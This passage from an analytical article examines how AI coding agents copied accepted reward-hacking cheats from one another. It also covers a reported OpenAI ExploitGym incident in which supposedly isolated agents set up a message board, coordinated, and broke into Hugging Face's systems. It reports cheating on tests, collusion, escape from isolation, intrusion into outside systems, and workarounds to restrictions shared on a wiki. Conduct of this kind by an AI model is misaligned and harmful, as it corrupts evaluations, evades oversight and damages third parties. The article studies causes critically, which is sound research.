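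Rejecting the cheats would then not be enough to prevent more cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Removing rejected work from the record might help more, but Vaid did not test that.

The timing of approval could also help explain why DeepMind's whistleblowers had so little effect. After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of Vaid's agents still cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

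Whether agents copied a cheat depended on the example they saw more than simple peer pressure would predict. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. In another experiment, agents working alone were no more likely to use cheating code when Vaid attributed it to a teammate whose work had been accepted.

The cheating depended on the combination of the record and the model, just as the collusion in the code-checking game depended on both the reward and the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the more resistant model does not always come from the same company. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often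 than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating could spread from agents built on small models to agents built on stronger ones.

Vaid's results show that an accepted cheat can cause other agents to cheat, but not how many of DeepMind's 14 cheaters were influenced in this way. Vaid's agents faced tasks that they could not pass honestly, whereas DeepMind's had already solved 37 problems. In Vaid's teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 37% of the DeepMind agents that knew of the flaw.

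### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to communicate and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

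OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research also investigated it, spending six days at OpenAI examining the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The results are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

#### How many joined

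About 1,200 agents used an unplanned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The share that joined depends heavily on which agents are counted in the total.

- Of all the agents that OpenAI launched, at most a few percent joined.
- Of the agents that used the board at any time during the period, about 58% joined.
- Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

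Agents usually reached the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, often on a task that could not be solved as intended. They may therefore have been more willing to attack than the agents that never found it, so the last figure does not show that the board turned almost any agent into an attacker. To measure the board's effect, someone would have to give access to a random selection of agents and compare them with the rest.

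Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face. The rise could reflect imitation, or hundreds of similar agents responding separately to the same good news. Some agents also gave others assignments. METR's analysis found that 25 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

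#### The scorer that did not exist

Knowing what the agents believed about the scoring helps explain their apparent motives. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce correct flags without completing the tasks. They thought this was not enough, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check that they had exploited the intended weakness. OpenAI had not included such a check. According to METR, the agents could have obtained a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

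The agents made the same kind of mistake, with larger consequences, as the participants who misunderstood how they would sell a $2 card. Under the real scoring rule, hacking Hugging Face gained the agents nothing they could not already get, but looking for information about the scorer made some sense under the rule they imagined. METR's analysis found that 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were interested in the scorer, and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

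OpenAI instead describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's classification is more detailed but not decisive, because AI agents did most of the analysis, METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and it considers the two main motives hard to tell apart. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that this model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

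If the agents had been told how the scorer worked, they could have submitted the flags immediately. That might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the cheating. Neither investigation reports testing this, though such a test would have been useful because it changes only what the agents believe about the rules.

#### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI found that for 198 of the 898 tasks, no model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

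This is strong evidence that difficulty was involved, and it is plausible that an agent that cannot succeed honestly would have more reason to look for other ways. But harder tasks also tend to produce longer runs, and an agent that works for days has more chances to come across a message board, whether or not its task is impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when it allowed them more reasoning. Giving agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same limits on their work would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of run length.

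#### Removing the message board

OpenAI intervened once before the attack, though not as an experiment. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June. After a security alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, replaced it with a fresh copy without the old messages, and tightened access. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

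The agents therefore did not need the old messages to start collaborating. Their training may have mattered more. According to OpenAI, the model that drove the attack had trained during a period when an unplanned message board was available, and training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. But in the new evaluation, the agents also had another shared service and more tasks that were impossible. Removing the old board therefore shows only that the remaining causes, including training and these conditions, were together enough to produce a new one.

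Early on 12 July, a large part of the group stopped running at the same moment for an unrelated reason, and the attack lost momentum. All 11 agents that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then. So many ordinary participants also stopped that the effect of losing the coordinators can't be separated from the effect of losing the others. The attack had also produced no useful information about the scorer.

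#### Training and safeguards

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show which model was more prone to attack, because they don't include how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

OpenAI gives more direct evidence about training. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards after exploiting their environment in ways OpenAI had not intended. This behaviour became more common over one training run that contributed to the internal model. The rewards are a likely cause, but the agents might also have found more exploits because they became more capable. OpenAI would have to repeat the training without these rewards to separate the two explanations.

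METR's remit did not cover whether training caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address its causes.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym evaluations. Preliminary results showed that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models used the software and instructions from OpenAI's Codex coding product instead of the sparser research setup. This is the closest either account comes to a counterfactual test of a suspected cause, and it suggests that the model's training alone does not explain the behaviour.

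In the test, the software and the instructions changed together, so either could have caused the drop. "Could fall" describes a favourable result, which may not be the average. METR reports that OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and closed it to researchers, so the test may have used a different one. A low rate of attacks by individual agents might also rise if hundreds of them found a way to share ideas.

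OpenAI's own decisions were also among the causes. It ran the evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and its improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

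OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Although that combination may have been rare, agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. Clark also describes the separate discovery of 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions in mid-June. OpenAI has acknowledged that incident too.
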